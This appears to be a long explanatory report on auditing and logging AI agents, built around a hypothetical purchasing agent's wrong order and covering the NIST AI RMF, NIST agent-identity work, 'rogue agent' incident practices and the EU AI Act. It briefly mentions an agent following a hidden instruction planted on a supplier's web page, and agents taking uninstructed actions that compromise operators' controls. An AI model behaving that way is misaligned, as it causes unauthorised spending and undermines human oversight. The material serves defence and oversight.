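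METR's evaluators had much greater access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers can't examine the evidence themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

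Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much of the talk of auditing AI companies is premature because auditors need claims they can clearly confirm or refute, and companies don't yet make standardised claims of that kind about risk. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If she is right, giving auditors more records will help less than it seems until companies also commit to specific claims.

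Ana's company could make such claims about its purchasing agent fairly easily, because a wrong payment is much simpler to define than misalignment. It could tell the payment service that its monitor catches at least 95% of planted orders to unapproved suppliers, and that a person checks every alert within an hour. An auditor could plant the orders without telling the monitoring team, compare when each alert was raised with when someone opened it, and choose which full traces to read. If the company chose the traces, the auditor would learn much less about the failures the company had missed.

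## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for

If Ana's company wants to show an auditor or a customer that it manages its agents properly, it can compare its records with a published framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (January 2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations in any industry that design, develop, deploy or use AI. A 2020 act of Congress required NIST to write it. The framework covers machine-based systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying levels of autonomy. The purchasing agent fits that description, although NIST published the framework before agents came into wide use.

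### How the framework fits together

NIST divides the work into four functions, the functions into categories, and the categories into subcategories. Each subcategory is one numbered outcome.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | Sets policies, roles and responsibilities | 6 | 19 |
| MAP | Works out what a system is for, what it consists of and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 |
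| MEASURE | Tests the system and monitors its risks | 4 | 22 |
| MANAGE | Decides what to do about the risks and responds when something goes wrong | 4 | 13 |

GOVERN applies to the whole organisation, while a company can carry out the other three functions separately for each AI system. GOVERN 1.6 is the sixth subcategory in GOVERN's first category, which covers policies and procedures. It begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". Like most subcategories, it describes the intended result, so the company has to decide how to achieve it and what would prove that it has.

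A company may apply a few of the framework's 72 subcategories or, if it has more staff, all of them. NIST says explicitly that the framework isn't meant as a checklist. It expects most users to set up GOVERN first, then MAP, and then MEASURE or MANAGE, returning to earlier functions as they learn more.

The AI RMF Playbook is an online companion to the framework that suggests actions for achieving its outcomes. Like the framework, it is voluntary, and organisations can pick the suggestions that suit them. NIST planned to update the Playbook more often than the framework and to review comments on it twice a year.

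NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to a particular use, industry or technology. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 helps organisations identify risks specific to generative AI and proposes actions to manage them, according to NIST's main web page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*. *NIST: Generative AI Profile*, a short summary by a contributor to the profile, describes it as covering 12 main risks and over 200 actions. The purchasing agent runs on a language model, so its developers and deployer could use the profile alongside the framework.

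### The current version

NIST is revising the framework but hasn't released a new version, so the January 2023 text is still current. NIST would number a minor revision 1.1 and a major one 2.0. According to NIST, the White House instructed it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The subcategories discussed below don't deal with those subjects, so their substance may well stay the same, though their numbers could change.

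Newer NIST documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" where the framework uses "AI". The change follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, so it covers the same systems (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

### GOVERN: policies and responsibilities

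GOVERN 1.5 calls for ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the company's risk management process and its results, not of the AI system. A monitor that checks the purchasing agent's orders is therefore not enough. Someone also has to check periodically whether the monitor, the spending limits and the approval rules still work, and the company has to decide how often. The evidence would be dated reviews by named people, along with any resulting changes. If a review after Ana's order led the company to replace version 17 of its payment policy, the policy's history should show that.

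The company can use its agent registry, which lists the purchasing agent and the supplier-search sub-agent, as evidence of the inventory in GOVERN 1.6. Those entries prove only that somebody registered these two agents, so the company can test the inventory by checking that every agent identifier in the payment service's log is in the registry. Under GOVERN 1.6, the resources for the inventory should also reflect the organisation's risk priorities. The company could reasonably search every week for unregistered agents that can spend money, and once a quarter for those that only summarise meetings.

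GOVERN 1.7 covers processes for decommissioning AI systems safely and without adding to the organisation's risks. The main evidence is the retirement event in the registry, which the purchasing agent won't have if it is still running. In that case, the company could show the record for an agent it has already retired, or set up a test agent with access to the same services and retire that.

Under GOVERN 2.1, the company documents who is responsible for AI risks and how those people communicate, and makes this clear throughout the organisation. The owner field in the registry covers the documentation. A delegation token doesn't, because it shows only that Ana authorised the agent, and the company also needs to record who has to act if the agent misbehaves. It is harder to show that the roles are clear. If Ana didn't know whom to tell about the wrong order, and her message sat in a general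 IT mailbox for three days, the company wouldn't have achieved the outcome even with the right owner in the registry. The time between her report and the owner's response is better evidence of clear roles than the registry entry.

GOVERN 6.1 calls for policies on AI risks from third parties, including the risk of infringing someone's rights. The company's contracts with the software vendor, the AI company and the payment service could require notice of model changes and access to relevant logs after an incident. The company could then use the registry's change events to check for missing notices. If the company's software detected a new model name and nobody can find a notice, either the supplier broke the contract or someone lost the notice.

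### MAP: purpose, oversight and components

The registry lists the purchasing agent's purpose as "Finds suppliers and orders spare parts". This is far too little for MAP 1.1, under which the company documents the intended purpose, the setting, the relevant laws, what users expect, possible harms and the assumptions behind the system's use.

One of those assumptions, that the agent would search only approved suppliers, was wrong in Ana's case. If someone had written it down, a tester could have checked it before the agent placed any orders. The traces can also show what people use the agent for. If a tenth of last month's requests were for office furniture, either the documented purpose is out of date or people are misusing the agent.

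Under MAP 3.5, the company has to define, assess and document its process for human oversight. A rule that a person must approve orders above 30,000 euros defines the process. Each approval record, with a copy of what the person saw, documents one use of it. Neither shows whether approvers notice mistakes. To assess that, the company could mix 20 fake orders to unapproved suppliers in with the real ones over a month and count how many the approvers refuse. The trace of Ana's order contains no approval because the payment policy did not require one.

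Under MAP 4.1, the company identifies the technical and legal risks of a system's components, including third-party data and software. GOVERN 6.1 covers the company's general policy on suppliers, and MAP 4.1 applies that policy to one agent. The registry already lists the agent's model, instructions and tools, so the company would add the supplier and risks of each. It can then compare the registry with the traces. If a tool appears in a trace but not in the registry, either nobody has assessed its risks or somebody did and forgot to update the registry.

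NIST recognises that the people in charge of one part of an AI system often can't see or control the others. The AI company may not know that its model helps to spend money, and Ana's company may not know how the AI company tested it. With a list of components, Ana's company at least knows what to ask each supplier.

### MEASURE: behaviour, accountability and new risks

MEASURE 2.4 is the outcome closest to the monitoring and logging that investigators need. Under it, the company monitors the behaviour of the AI system and its components in production. The purchasing agent's traces and the monitor's alerts would be the evidence. Because the outcome includes components, the company should monitor the supplier search as well as the final order.

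The wording doesn't mention keeping records. A filter that checked every order and stored nothing would arguably meet it, but the company would have little to show an auditor.

Under MEASURE 2.8, the company examines and documents the risks associated with transparency and accountability. It could meet the literal wording by recording that it can't trace its agent's orders, which would still be useful to know before something goes wrong. A practical way to examine the risk is to pick 50 old orders and try to establish which agent and version placed each one, on whose authority and through which steps. The written results, including any orders nobody could trace, are the evidence.

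NIST associates transparency with what happened, explainability with how the system made a decision, and interpretability with why it made that decision. A trace mainly shows what happened. NIST's idea of transparency also includes who decided to deploy a system and when. Those facts belong in the registry's history, so a test that used only traces would miss them.

MEASURE 3.1 calls for organizations to have the people, methods and documentation to regularly identify and track AI risks, including ones nobody anticipated. Ana's order revealed one such risk, that the agent can lose a requirement when it hands a task to a sub-agent. The company could add this to its list of known risks, assign it an owner, and search old traces for other cases. Suppose the approved-list requirement was missing from 63 of 900 supplier searches (7%) in the month before her order, and from 4 of 880 in the month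 after the company changed the scaffold to add the list every time. That is progress, but the company should investigate the remaining four, because the scaffold should have added the list to those searches too. The company can count these cases only if it has kept the text of the tasks that the agent gave its sub-agent.

### MANAGE: stopping the agent and handling incidents

Under MANAGE 2.4, the company has and uses ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system that doesn't behave as intended, and the people responsible understand their roles. For the purchasing agent, disengaging could mean disconnecting the payment service while people keep using the supplier search. Deactivating would stop the whole agent, and superseding would replace it, perhaps with Ana's colleagues placing orders by hand. If the company deactivated the agent after her report, the quarantine event and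 the payment service's first refusal would be the evidence. The decision also depends on MAP 1.1, since people may disagree about whether the agent is behaving as intended if nobody has described what it was meant to do.

Monitoring under MANAGE 4.1 is much broader than under MEASURE 2.4. The company carries out a plan that covers user feedback, appeals, overrides, decommissioning, incident response, recovery and change management. Much of the evidence therefore comes from outside the traces, such as Ana's complaint or a record that somebody cancelled an order. The agent began to favour quick delivery after an edit to its instructions. If someone in purchasing could make that edit without review, the company wasn't managing changes properly, even if its traces were excellent.

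MANAGE 4.3 asks the company to tell the people concerned about incidents and errors, and to follow and document a process for tracking them, responding and recovering. In Ana's case, the company should tell the vendor, the payment service and probably the supplier, who may already be packing 40 pumps. An incident record could link order PO-77120 to its trace, the copy of the agent that placed it, the delegation token and the messages sent to each party. Because MANAGE 4.3 includes errors, the company should also record a wrong order that someone cancelled in time. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), which covers more capable agents, makes collecting and keeping evidence a separate practice.

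### Evidence for the purchasing agent

For every one of these outcomes, a company can have a good plan on paper without following it. An auditor should therefore ask for both the plan and a record of its use:

| Subcategory | The plan | A record of its use |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.5: review of risk management | Review schedule | Dated review and the policy changes it led to |
| GOVERN 1.6: inventory | Rule that only registered agents receive credentials | Registry entries for all agents in the payment service's log |
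| GOVERN 1.7: decommissioning | Retirement procedure | Retirement event and failed attempts to use the old credentials |
| GOVERN 2.1: roles | Named owner and backup | Time from Ana's report to the owner's response |
| GOVERN 6.1: third parties | Contract terms on notice and access to logs | Change events with the supplier's notice attached |
| MAP 1.1: purpose and context | Description of uses, assumptions and possible harms | Comparison of real requests with the description |
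| MAP 3.5: human oversight | Rule on which orders need approval | Approvals, what each person saw, and results for fake orders |
| MAP 4.1: components | List of components, suppliers and risks | Traces with no unlisted model or tool |
| MEASURE 2.4: behaviour in production | Monitoring rules | Traces and alerts for the agent and its sub-agent |
| MEASURE 2.8: transparency and accountability | Method for tracing a sample of orders | Results, including the failures |
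| MEASURE 3.1: emerging risks | List of known risks and their owners | Monthly count of searches without the approved list |
| MANAGE 2.4: deactivation | Shutdown procedure | Quarantine event and each service's first refusal |
| MANAGE 4.1: monitoring after deployment | Plan for complaints, overrides and changes | Ana's complaint and the review of the edited instructions |
| MANAGE 4.3: incidents | Incident procedure | Incident record linked to the order, trace and delegation |

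A company could use the same table to plan its work. In NIST's terms, a Current Profile describes how an organisation manages AI now, and a Target Profile describes what it wants to achieve. The organisation compares the two to see what is left to do, then decides what to do first. Ana's company would probably start with MAP 3.5, because a person who saw the supplier's name and the price might have stopped the order.

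### Measuring traceability

NIST doesn't provide metrics for these outcomes. It notes that there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. The following measures are illustrations and not NIST's own, with invented results for one month at Ana's company:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable orders | Orders traceable to one copy of the agent and one authoriser, divided by all the agent's orders in the payment service's log | 1,860 of 2,000 (93%) |
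| Complete traces | Runs with no missing records, divided by all runs | 28,830 of 30,000 (96.1%) |
| Registered agents | Agents with a registry entry, divided by all agents found in outside services' logs | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Time to revoke | Time from the decision to stop the agent until every service refuses it, in ten drills | Median 60 seconds, slowest 58 minutes |

For the first measure, the company should take the total from the payment service. If its own log contained only 1,960 of the 2,000 orders, using that total would raise the result to 95%, because the calculation would omit the 40 unlogged orders.

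The company should also calculate the share by value. Suppose the 2,000 orders were worth 4 million euros and the 140 it couldn't attribute were worth 600,000 euros. It could attribute only 85% of the money, which suggests that the gaps are mostly in larger orders.

Complete traces are harder to achieve than they may seem, because a run has many records and losing one makes the trace incomplete. If a run has *n* records and the software saves each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected share of complete traces is:

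*p*ⁿ

With 40 records per run and 1,000 runs a day:

| Records saved | Complete traces | Incomplete traces a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 66.9% | 331 |
| 99.9% | 96.1% | 39 |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 4 |

A logging system that saves 99% of records would therefore leave about a third of the runs with gaps. Losses often happen together, for instance when the logging service is down for ten minutes. The same number of lost records would then affect fewer runs, but those runs might have almost no records left. The company should look at which records are missing as well as how many, because a missing payment matters more than a missing catalogue search, which may not matter at all.

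Time to revoke has the clearest basis in the framework, because MEASURE 2.6 lists response times for system failures among the things safety metrics should reflect. In this example, nine of the ten drills took 75 seconds or less, but in the tenth, one service kept accepting an old token for 58 minutes. The average is nearly seven minutes, which isn't close to the time for any drill. The slowest time is the most important because the agent could have kept placing orders until then. The measure also leaves out the time before anyone decides to stop the agent, so revoking access in 60 seconds won't help with a mistaken order that Ana notices only when the invoice arrives.

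If an auditor checks only a sample, the result is less certain. NIST recommends including measures of uncertainty with performance results. If the auditor picks 50 orders at random and can trace every one, up to about 6% of all the company's orders could still be untraceable, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a sample of 300 and no failures, the limit falls to about 1%.

NIST also warns that people can oversimplify or game measurements. Ana's company could raise its share of attributable orders to nearly 100% by entering the head of purchasing as the authoriser whenever the real one was unknown. Every order would then list exactly one authoriser, but often the wrong one. The auditor could catch this by asking 50 of the people named in the records whether they requested the orders.

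None of these measures covers an action that is missing from both companies' logs. Under MEASURE 1.1, the company should document this gap along with any other risks it can't measure. It also has to decide what results are good enough, because under MAP 1.5 each organisation determines its own risk tolerance. Attributing 93% of orders might be fine if the rest were for printer paper, but it would be hard to defend if they included orders for 48,000 euros.

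## What NIST leaves to developers and deployers

Suppose a competitor of Ana's company also runs a purchasing agent and reports that it can attribute 99% of its orders, compared with 93% at Ana's company. The competitor counts an order as attributable if the log includes an agent's name. Ana's company also requires a record of which running copy placed the order and who authorised it. By Ana's company's definition, the competitor can attribute 1,200 of its 2,000 orders, or 60%.

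Both companies can say that they follow the AI RMF, because NIST doesn't define this measure. NIST also doesn't fix the format of an identifier, the fields in a log, how long to keep records, how fast to cut off an agent or when a monitor should raise an alert. The two companies might have chosen:

| Choice | Ana's company | The competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | One for each agent and each running copy | One for each department |
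| Log contents | Full text of every payment run | Tool names and times |
| Retention | Two years | 30 days |
| Target for cutting off an agent | Two minutes | The end of the next working day |
| Alert | Any order above 30,000 euros or to an unapproved supplier | Any order above 100,000 euros |

If someone discovered a wrong order only when the invoice arrived six weeks later, the competitor would already have deleted its log. Its monitor wouldn't have flagged a 48,000-euro order either. Yet the competitor could show an auditor a written policy for each row and evidence that it had followed that policy.

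### Thresholds and definitions

NIST has good reasons to leave some of this open. The framework is for every industry, and a two-minute target would be far too slow for an agent that trades shares and needlessly strict for one that summarises meetings. The framework is also voluntary, so a small company might ignore it entirely if it required a long list of log fields. A fixed list could also lead companies to collect personal data they don't need.

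General wording also lasts longer. The subcategories date from January 2023 and still apply to the purchasing agent. If NIST had specified log fields then, it would probably have had to revise them several times by now, since OpenTelemetry is still renaming its log fields.

The main objection is that each company sets its own target, chooses the measure and decides whether it has succeeded, so meeting an easy target looks as good as meeting a hard one. A company that looks carefully for gaps may even appear worse than one that doesn't, as in the example of the two purchasing agents. Different choices also make records hard to combine when an incident involves several companies. The payment service may have kept excellent records that nobody can match with the competitor's, because the competitor never stored the order numbers.

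The arguments for flexibility are much stronger for thresholds than for definitions. NIST could define an attributable order and still let each company decide whether 93% is good enough. It already does something similar for people who log in to online services. Its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, set out three levels of assurance, so a bank can require level 2 and its suppliers will know what that means. Levels for agents' records might look like this:

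1. The record names the agent.
2. The record also identifies the running copy, its version and the person or system that authorised the action.
3. Someone outside the company can check that nobody has altered the record, and can compare it with another party's.

A company could choose level 1 for meeting summaries and level 3 for payments. Its customers could then compare it with other companies without knowing how its software works. NIST has no such levels for agents, though it did a lot of work on agents in 2026.

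### What NIST asked the industry

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a request for information about securing AI agents. The request sets no rules, but the responses show where companies agree. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), a digest of the filings, reports that Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others wanted agents to have distinct identities with verifiable credentials, limited permissions, and revocation at machine speed. The digest also reports a consensus that SP 800-63 is the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

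The OpenID Foundation's group was more cautious in its filing, which described a mismatch between the fine-grained results people expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. If the group is right, a new standard for agents wouldn't help much until organisations had installed the systems the standard relies on.

The same centre announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. It aims to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative establishes a government program for this work, but it contains no requirements for companies to comply with.

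### The NCCoE concept paper

The most detailed proposal comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security systems from products that companies can already buy. In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues outlined a possible project on agents' identities and permissions. It has five areas of interest, and the paper lists six technical standards that the project might use. The paper doesn't assign the standards to the areas, but they match up roughly as follows:

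| Area | What it could show about Ana's order | Candidate standards |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Software placed the order | SPIFFE/SPIRE, SCIM |
| Authorisation | The agent had permission to pay | OAuth, Next Generation Access Control, Model Context Protocol |
| Access delegation | The agent was acting for Ana | OAuth, OpenID Connect |
| Logging and transparency | What the agent did and what came of it | None |
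| Tracking data flows | Where the supplier's name came from | None |

OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and lets a service identify who has logged in. Next Generation Access Control represents an organisation's access rules as a graph connecting users, objects and their attributes. It can change those rules in response to events, which would suit an agent whose spending limit drops during a negotiation.

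None of the six standards is for logging or for recording where information came from. This matters for Ana's order, because the agent had a valid identity and permission, and the mistake came from the information it passed to its sub-agent. The paper's current list is therefore more useful for showing who acted than for showing what went wrong. NIST invited suggestions for other standards, so the gap may not last.

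The paper also contains a long list of questions. NIST asked whether the data attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and whether the identity should depend on particular hardware. It asked how to give an agent as few permissions as possible when nobody can fully predict what it will need. It also asked how to issue, update and revoke keys, but did not propose a time limit for revocation.

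In response to the question about hardware, Spruce Systems (2026), a vendor of identity software, proposed tying each agent's identity to specific hardware, software and organisational boundaries, so that people can attribute actions and hold organisations accountable. This is sensible for a running copy. If the company using the purchasing agent applied the same rule to the registered agent, moving the agent to a new server would create a new agent, and the company would have to connect the two histories.

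NIST asked how to make sure that agents "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Tamper-evident logs are a more realistic goal than tamper-proof ones, and an agent's stated intent may not be its real reason for acting. A more useful question would be how software outside the agent can record every consequential action before allowing it.

According to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions asked for durable logging and for a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did. They also wanted the limits of a delegation and the context of a transaction to be auditable. Companies could agree with all of this and still implement it differently, since "durable" might mean 90 days to one and seven years to another.

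### Agents left out of the project

Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. They exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, though later phases could cover public-facing agents and those that individuals use. Their suggested examples are agents that help office staff, analyse security information, or develop and deploy software, and none of these agents makes payments.

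The project could therefore help Ana's company connect its agent to its own supplier database, but it would do much less for a payment service that receives an order from an agent it has never seen. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge in their August post for NIST that when consumers send agents to a company's website, the company has little or no control over the agents' identities and may struggle to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is looking at credentials that would link an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

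Starting inside organisations is reasonable, because a company can require its own agents to register, while a website can't require this of the agents that visit it. But this means NIST's first practical example will leave out interactions between agents and outside parties, which have the least reason to trust each other.

### How far the project has got

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk Galluzzo gave on 10 November. The demonstration was still only planned at that point. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE offers a summary of the comments and invites more at any time. It describes a draft project description as a future step and leaves open whether a demonstration is the best approach.

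*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out NIST's design principles. Fisher and Galluzzo had promised in August that the next post in their series would cover the principles needed for durable agent design. Designers can use the tenets now, without waiting for the demonstration. But because the tenets are a blog post, an auditor can't hold a company to them unless the company has adopted them as policy.

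If the project goes ahead, its main result will be a practice guide describing example systems built in the NCCoE's laboratories. The guide would save Ana's company a lot of work, because the company could copy settings that someone had already tested together. It would show one way to build the system, and companies that built theirs differently could still say they followed the AI RMF.

Work on tokens is further along. NIST (2026) finished its guidelines on protecting tokens in September, and Booth and colleagues had already listed the draft among the documents they would apply. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines recommend how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens. A company outside government could use them to help protect its own agents' tokens, including the one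 the purchasing agent used, but they don't specify what the agent's log should contain.

### When an agent acts without instructions

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving highly capable agents. The press has called these agents "rogue", as in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). The first practices cover technical controls and staff preparation, followed by monitoring, collecting evidence, shutting down the activity and checking the agent's containment before it starts again. The last three cover telling affected parties, the government and the public. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test such agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to deployers.

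The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. Whether Ana's order fits this definition depends on why it went wrong:

| Cause | Would it be a control incident? |
|---|---|
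| The model left out the approved-supplier requirement | Probably, if 48,000 euros counts as significant |
| A supplier's web page contained a hidden instruction that the agent followed | No, because an attacker directed the action |
| Someone at the company had told the agent to use any supplier | No, because the operator directed the action |

The payment is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, investigators need the text that the model received, so a company that logs only tool names and times couldn't classify its own incidents. The definition also leaves each company to decide what "significant" means. One might report every wrong payment above 1,000 euros and another only those that threaten its business.

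gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, summarises a second definition, for near-misses. These are events that didn't become control incidents but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. If an approver had refused Ana's order because the supplier wasn't on the list, that could be a near-miss. Counting such refusals would show the company that its agent was ignoring the list before any money left the account.

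In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the NIST document leaves victims dangerously exposed. This seems a little harsh, since coordinating with affected parties is one of the ten practices. But the practices are voluntary and meant for the organisations that run the agents, so a company harmed by someone else's agent couldn't use them to demand the agent's log.

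The division of responsibility between the organisations that build an agent and those that run it is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists monitoring, collecting evidence and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. Ana's software vendor or AI company may not keep the evidence her company needs, but her company can settle this by contract without waiting for NIST.

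### Control overlays

NIST also publishes a more prescriptive document, SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US government agencies use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

The catalogue is much more specific about logs than the AI RMF. Its control AU-3 requires an audit record to show what type of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. AU-9 covers protecting the records, and AU-10 covers proving who took an action. The competitor's log of tool names and times would fail AU-3 because it leaves out the outcome and the people and agents involved.

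But even this catalogue leaves blanks for organisations to fill in. AU-11 requires them to keep audit records for a period they define themselves. Overlays can fill in such blanks, so the overlays for agents could set a common minimum retention period. They could also require each record to identify the running copy of the agent and the person who delegated the task. If they only repeat the general controls, two agencies could follow the same overlay and still have records that are hard to compare.

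### Decisions that remain open

For now, a developer or deployer has to make most of these decisions alone:

| Decision | Options | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| What gets its own identifier? | Each agent, or each running copy as well | With one identifier per agent, a fault in one copy may force the company to stop them all |
| Who writes the log? | The scaffold, a gateway, or both | A single log is cheaper, but nothing in the company can contradict it |
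| What does the log contain? | Basic facts, or the full text of risky runs | Basic facts protect privacy but may not reveal why an order went wrong |
| How long does the company keep it? | A fixed period, or until the deadline for disputes | A fixed period is simpler, but may end before anyone notices the problem |
| How fast must revocation be? | When tokens expire, or at the next request | Waiting is more reliable if the authorisation server fails, but lets the agent continue for longer |
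| When does the monitor alert someone? | At fixed limits, or at unusual behaviour too | Fixed limits are easy to explain, but people can split an order to stay below them |
| Who else can verify the log? | Nobody, a business partner, or the public | Without an outside party, the log is weak evidence in a dispute |
| Which outside agents may connect? | Registered agents only, or any agent with limited access | Registration is safer, but turns away honest customers whose agents are new |
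| What counts as an incident? | Actual losses, or near-misses too | Counting near-misses gives earlier warnings, but makes a careful company look accident-prone |

A company that is unsure should first decide which identifiers to use and what to log, because it can't go back and add an instance identifier to last month's orders or recover text it never recorded. It can adjust the rest, such as alert thresholds, with little loss as it learns how its agents behave.

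Business partners can also close part of the gap themselves. Ana's company and its payment service could agree on which fields both will record, how long to keep them, and how to count orders that don't match. They wouldn't have to wait for a standard, but the company would need a separate agreement with each of its other partners.

### Microsoft's assessment of its own toolkit

Developers have started to fill the gap themselves. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software for controlling and recording what agents do. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) compares the toolkit with the framework and finds that the toolkit fully addresses 12 of 19 subcategories and partially addresses the other 7.

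The AI RMF has 19 categories, divided into 72 subcategories. Microsoft assessed 19 items, which matches the number of categories, but it changed what some of them cover. In NIST's text, for example, GOVERN 6 is about risks from third parties. Microsoft puts third parties under GOVERN 4 and uses GOVERN 6 for meeting applicable requirements. Its evidence for GOVERN 6 is a list of its own comparisons with other frameworks.

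Scoring whole categories can hide missing parts. Microsoft marks GOVERN 1 as fully addressed and identifies no gaps. That category includes keeping an inventory of AI systems and retiring them safely, but the only evidence Microsoft lists is software for writing, checking and enforcing policies. The toolkit may well have an inventory elsewhere, but a reader who saw only the score would assume that Microsoft had checked for one.

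The scale is also generous, because an item counts as a gap only if no code or documentation addresses it. For GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity and expertise, Microsoft gives a partial score based on documents such as a contributors' guide and a code of conduct. It admits that this is mainly a job for an organisation and usually outside the scope of such a toolkit.

GOVERN 2, on accountability, gets full marks. The evidence includes a tamper-evident log, an agent identifier in each log entry, and a way to divide blame among agents using the Shapley value. This formula from game theory measures how much each cause adds to the harm, averaged over every order in which the causes could combine.

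The reruns of Ana's order can show how this works. The agent chose an unapproved supplier in 16 of 20 runs when it had the instruction about quick delivery and the sub-agent lacked the approved-list requirement. It did so in 8 runs with only the missing requirement and in 1 with only the instruction. Suppose it never did so with neither. Then the shares are:

- instruction about quick delivery: ((1 − 0) + (16 − 8)) / 2 = 4.5 runs
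- missing requirement: ((8 − 0) + (16 − 1)) / 2 = 11.5 runs

The shares add up to the 16 bad runs, with most of the blame assigned to the missing requirement. This could help the company decide what to fix first. But GOVERN 2 also covers people's responsibilities, and a formula can't ensure that Ana knows whom to call. "Fully addressed" is too strong because only the company can assign accountability, although software can support it.

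Microsoft is more open about other weaknesses:

| Area | Gaps that Microsoft admits |
|---|---|
| MAP 3: benefits and costs | It has measured the toolkit's speed, but has no way to estimate its value to a business |
| MAP 5: effects on people | It finds personal data only by matching text patterns, and has no tests for bias, no system for managing consent and no automated handling of people's requests for their data |
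| MEASURE 2: evaluation | It has no formal process for testing whether a model's answers are accurate |

The last gap matters particularly for a purchasing agent. The toolkit could check that an order complied with company policy and write a protected record of it, even if no one had tested how often the agent picks the right supplier.

Microsoft states that its document isn't a certification or an outside audit, and that organisations must do their own assessments with qualified auditors. The document names the files that support most of its claims, and customers can read them because the code is public, which is more than most self-assessments allow.

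Even a perfect score would measure only what the toolkit can do. The toolkit has strict, permissive and audit modes, so two customers could install the same version and set it up differently. In audit mode, it would presumably record an order that broke the rules without stopping it. Ana's company would have to show its own settings, policies and test results rather than rely on Microsoft's score.

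### An independent profile

Organizations that don't sell agent software can also interpret the framework. In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which applies the AI RMF's four functions to AI agents. A company that uses a profile like this works from a list of practices it didn't write, so an auditor can see if the company has left out an awkward topic.

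The Berkeley profile is still voluntary, and Berkeley doesn't inspect the companies that use it. A customer could give the profile more weight by naming it in a contract, listing the practices that apply to payments, and choosing who will test them. For instance, the payment service could require Ana's company to have an outside auditor trace 50 orders a year, using the same definition of an attributable order for every customer.

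## Binding record-keeping rules and guidance outside NIST

The AI RMF and the Berkeley profile are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is law, and authorities can fine companies that break its logging rules. It covers providers that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If Ana's company is in the EU, being based in California doesn't exempt its software vendor.

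Most of the Act's record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that is already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

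The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The software vendor is the provider of the purchasing agent, since the AI company supplies only the model. Ana's company is the deployer. If it had built the agent for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer.

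### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The provider has to work out which events those are. One provider might log the full text of each step and another only the times of tool calls, and both could argue that they had complied.

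Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police database. The logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system checked, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. If the same list applied to Ana's order, the log would record when the agent ran, which supplier database it checked, which search found the wrong supplier, and that nobody verified the result. The investigators would still not know which copy of the agent was running or what its instructions were.

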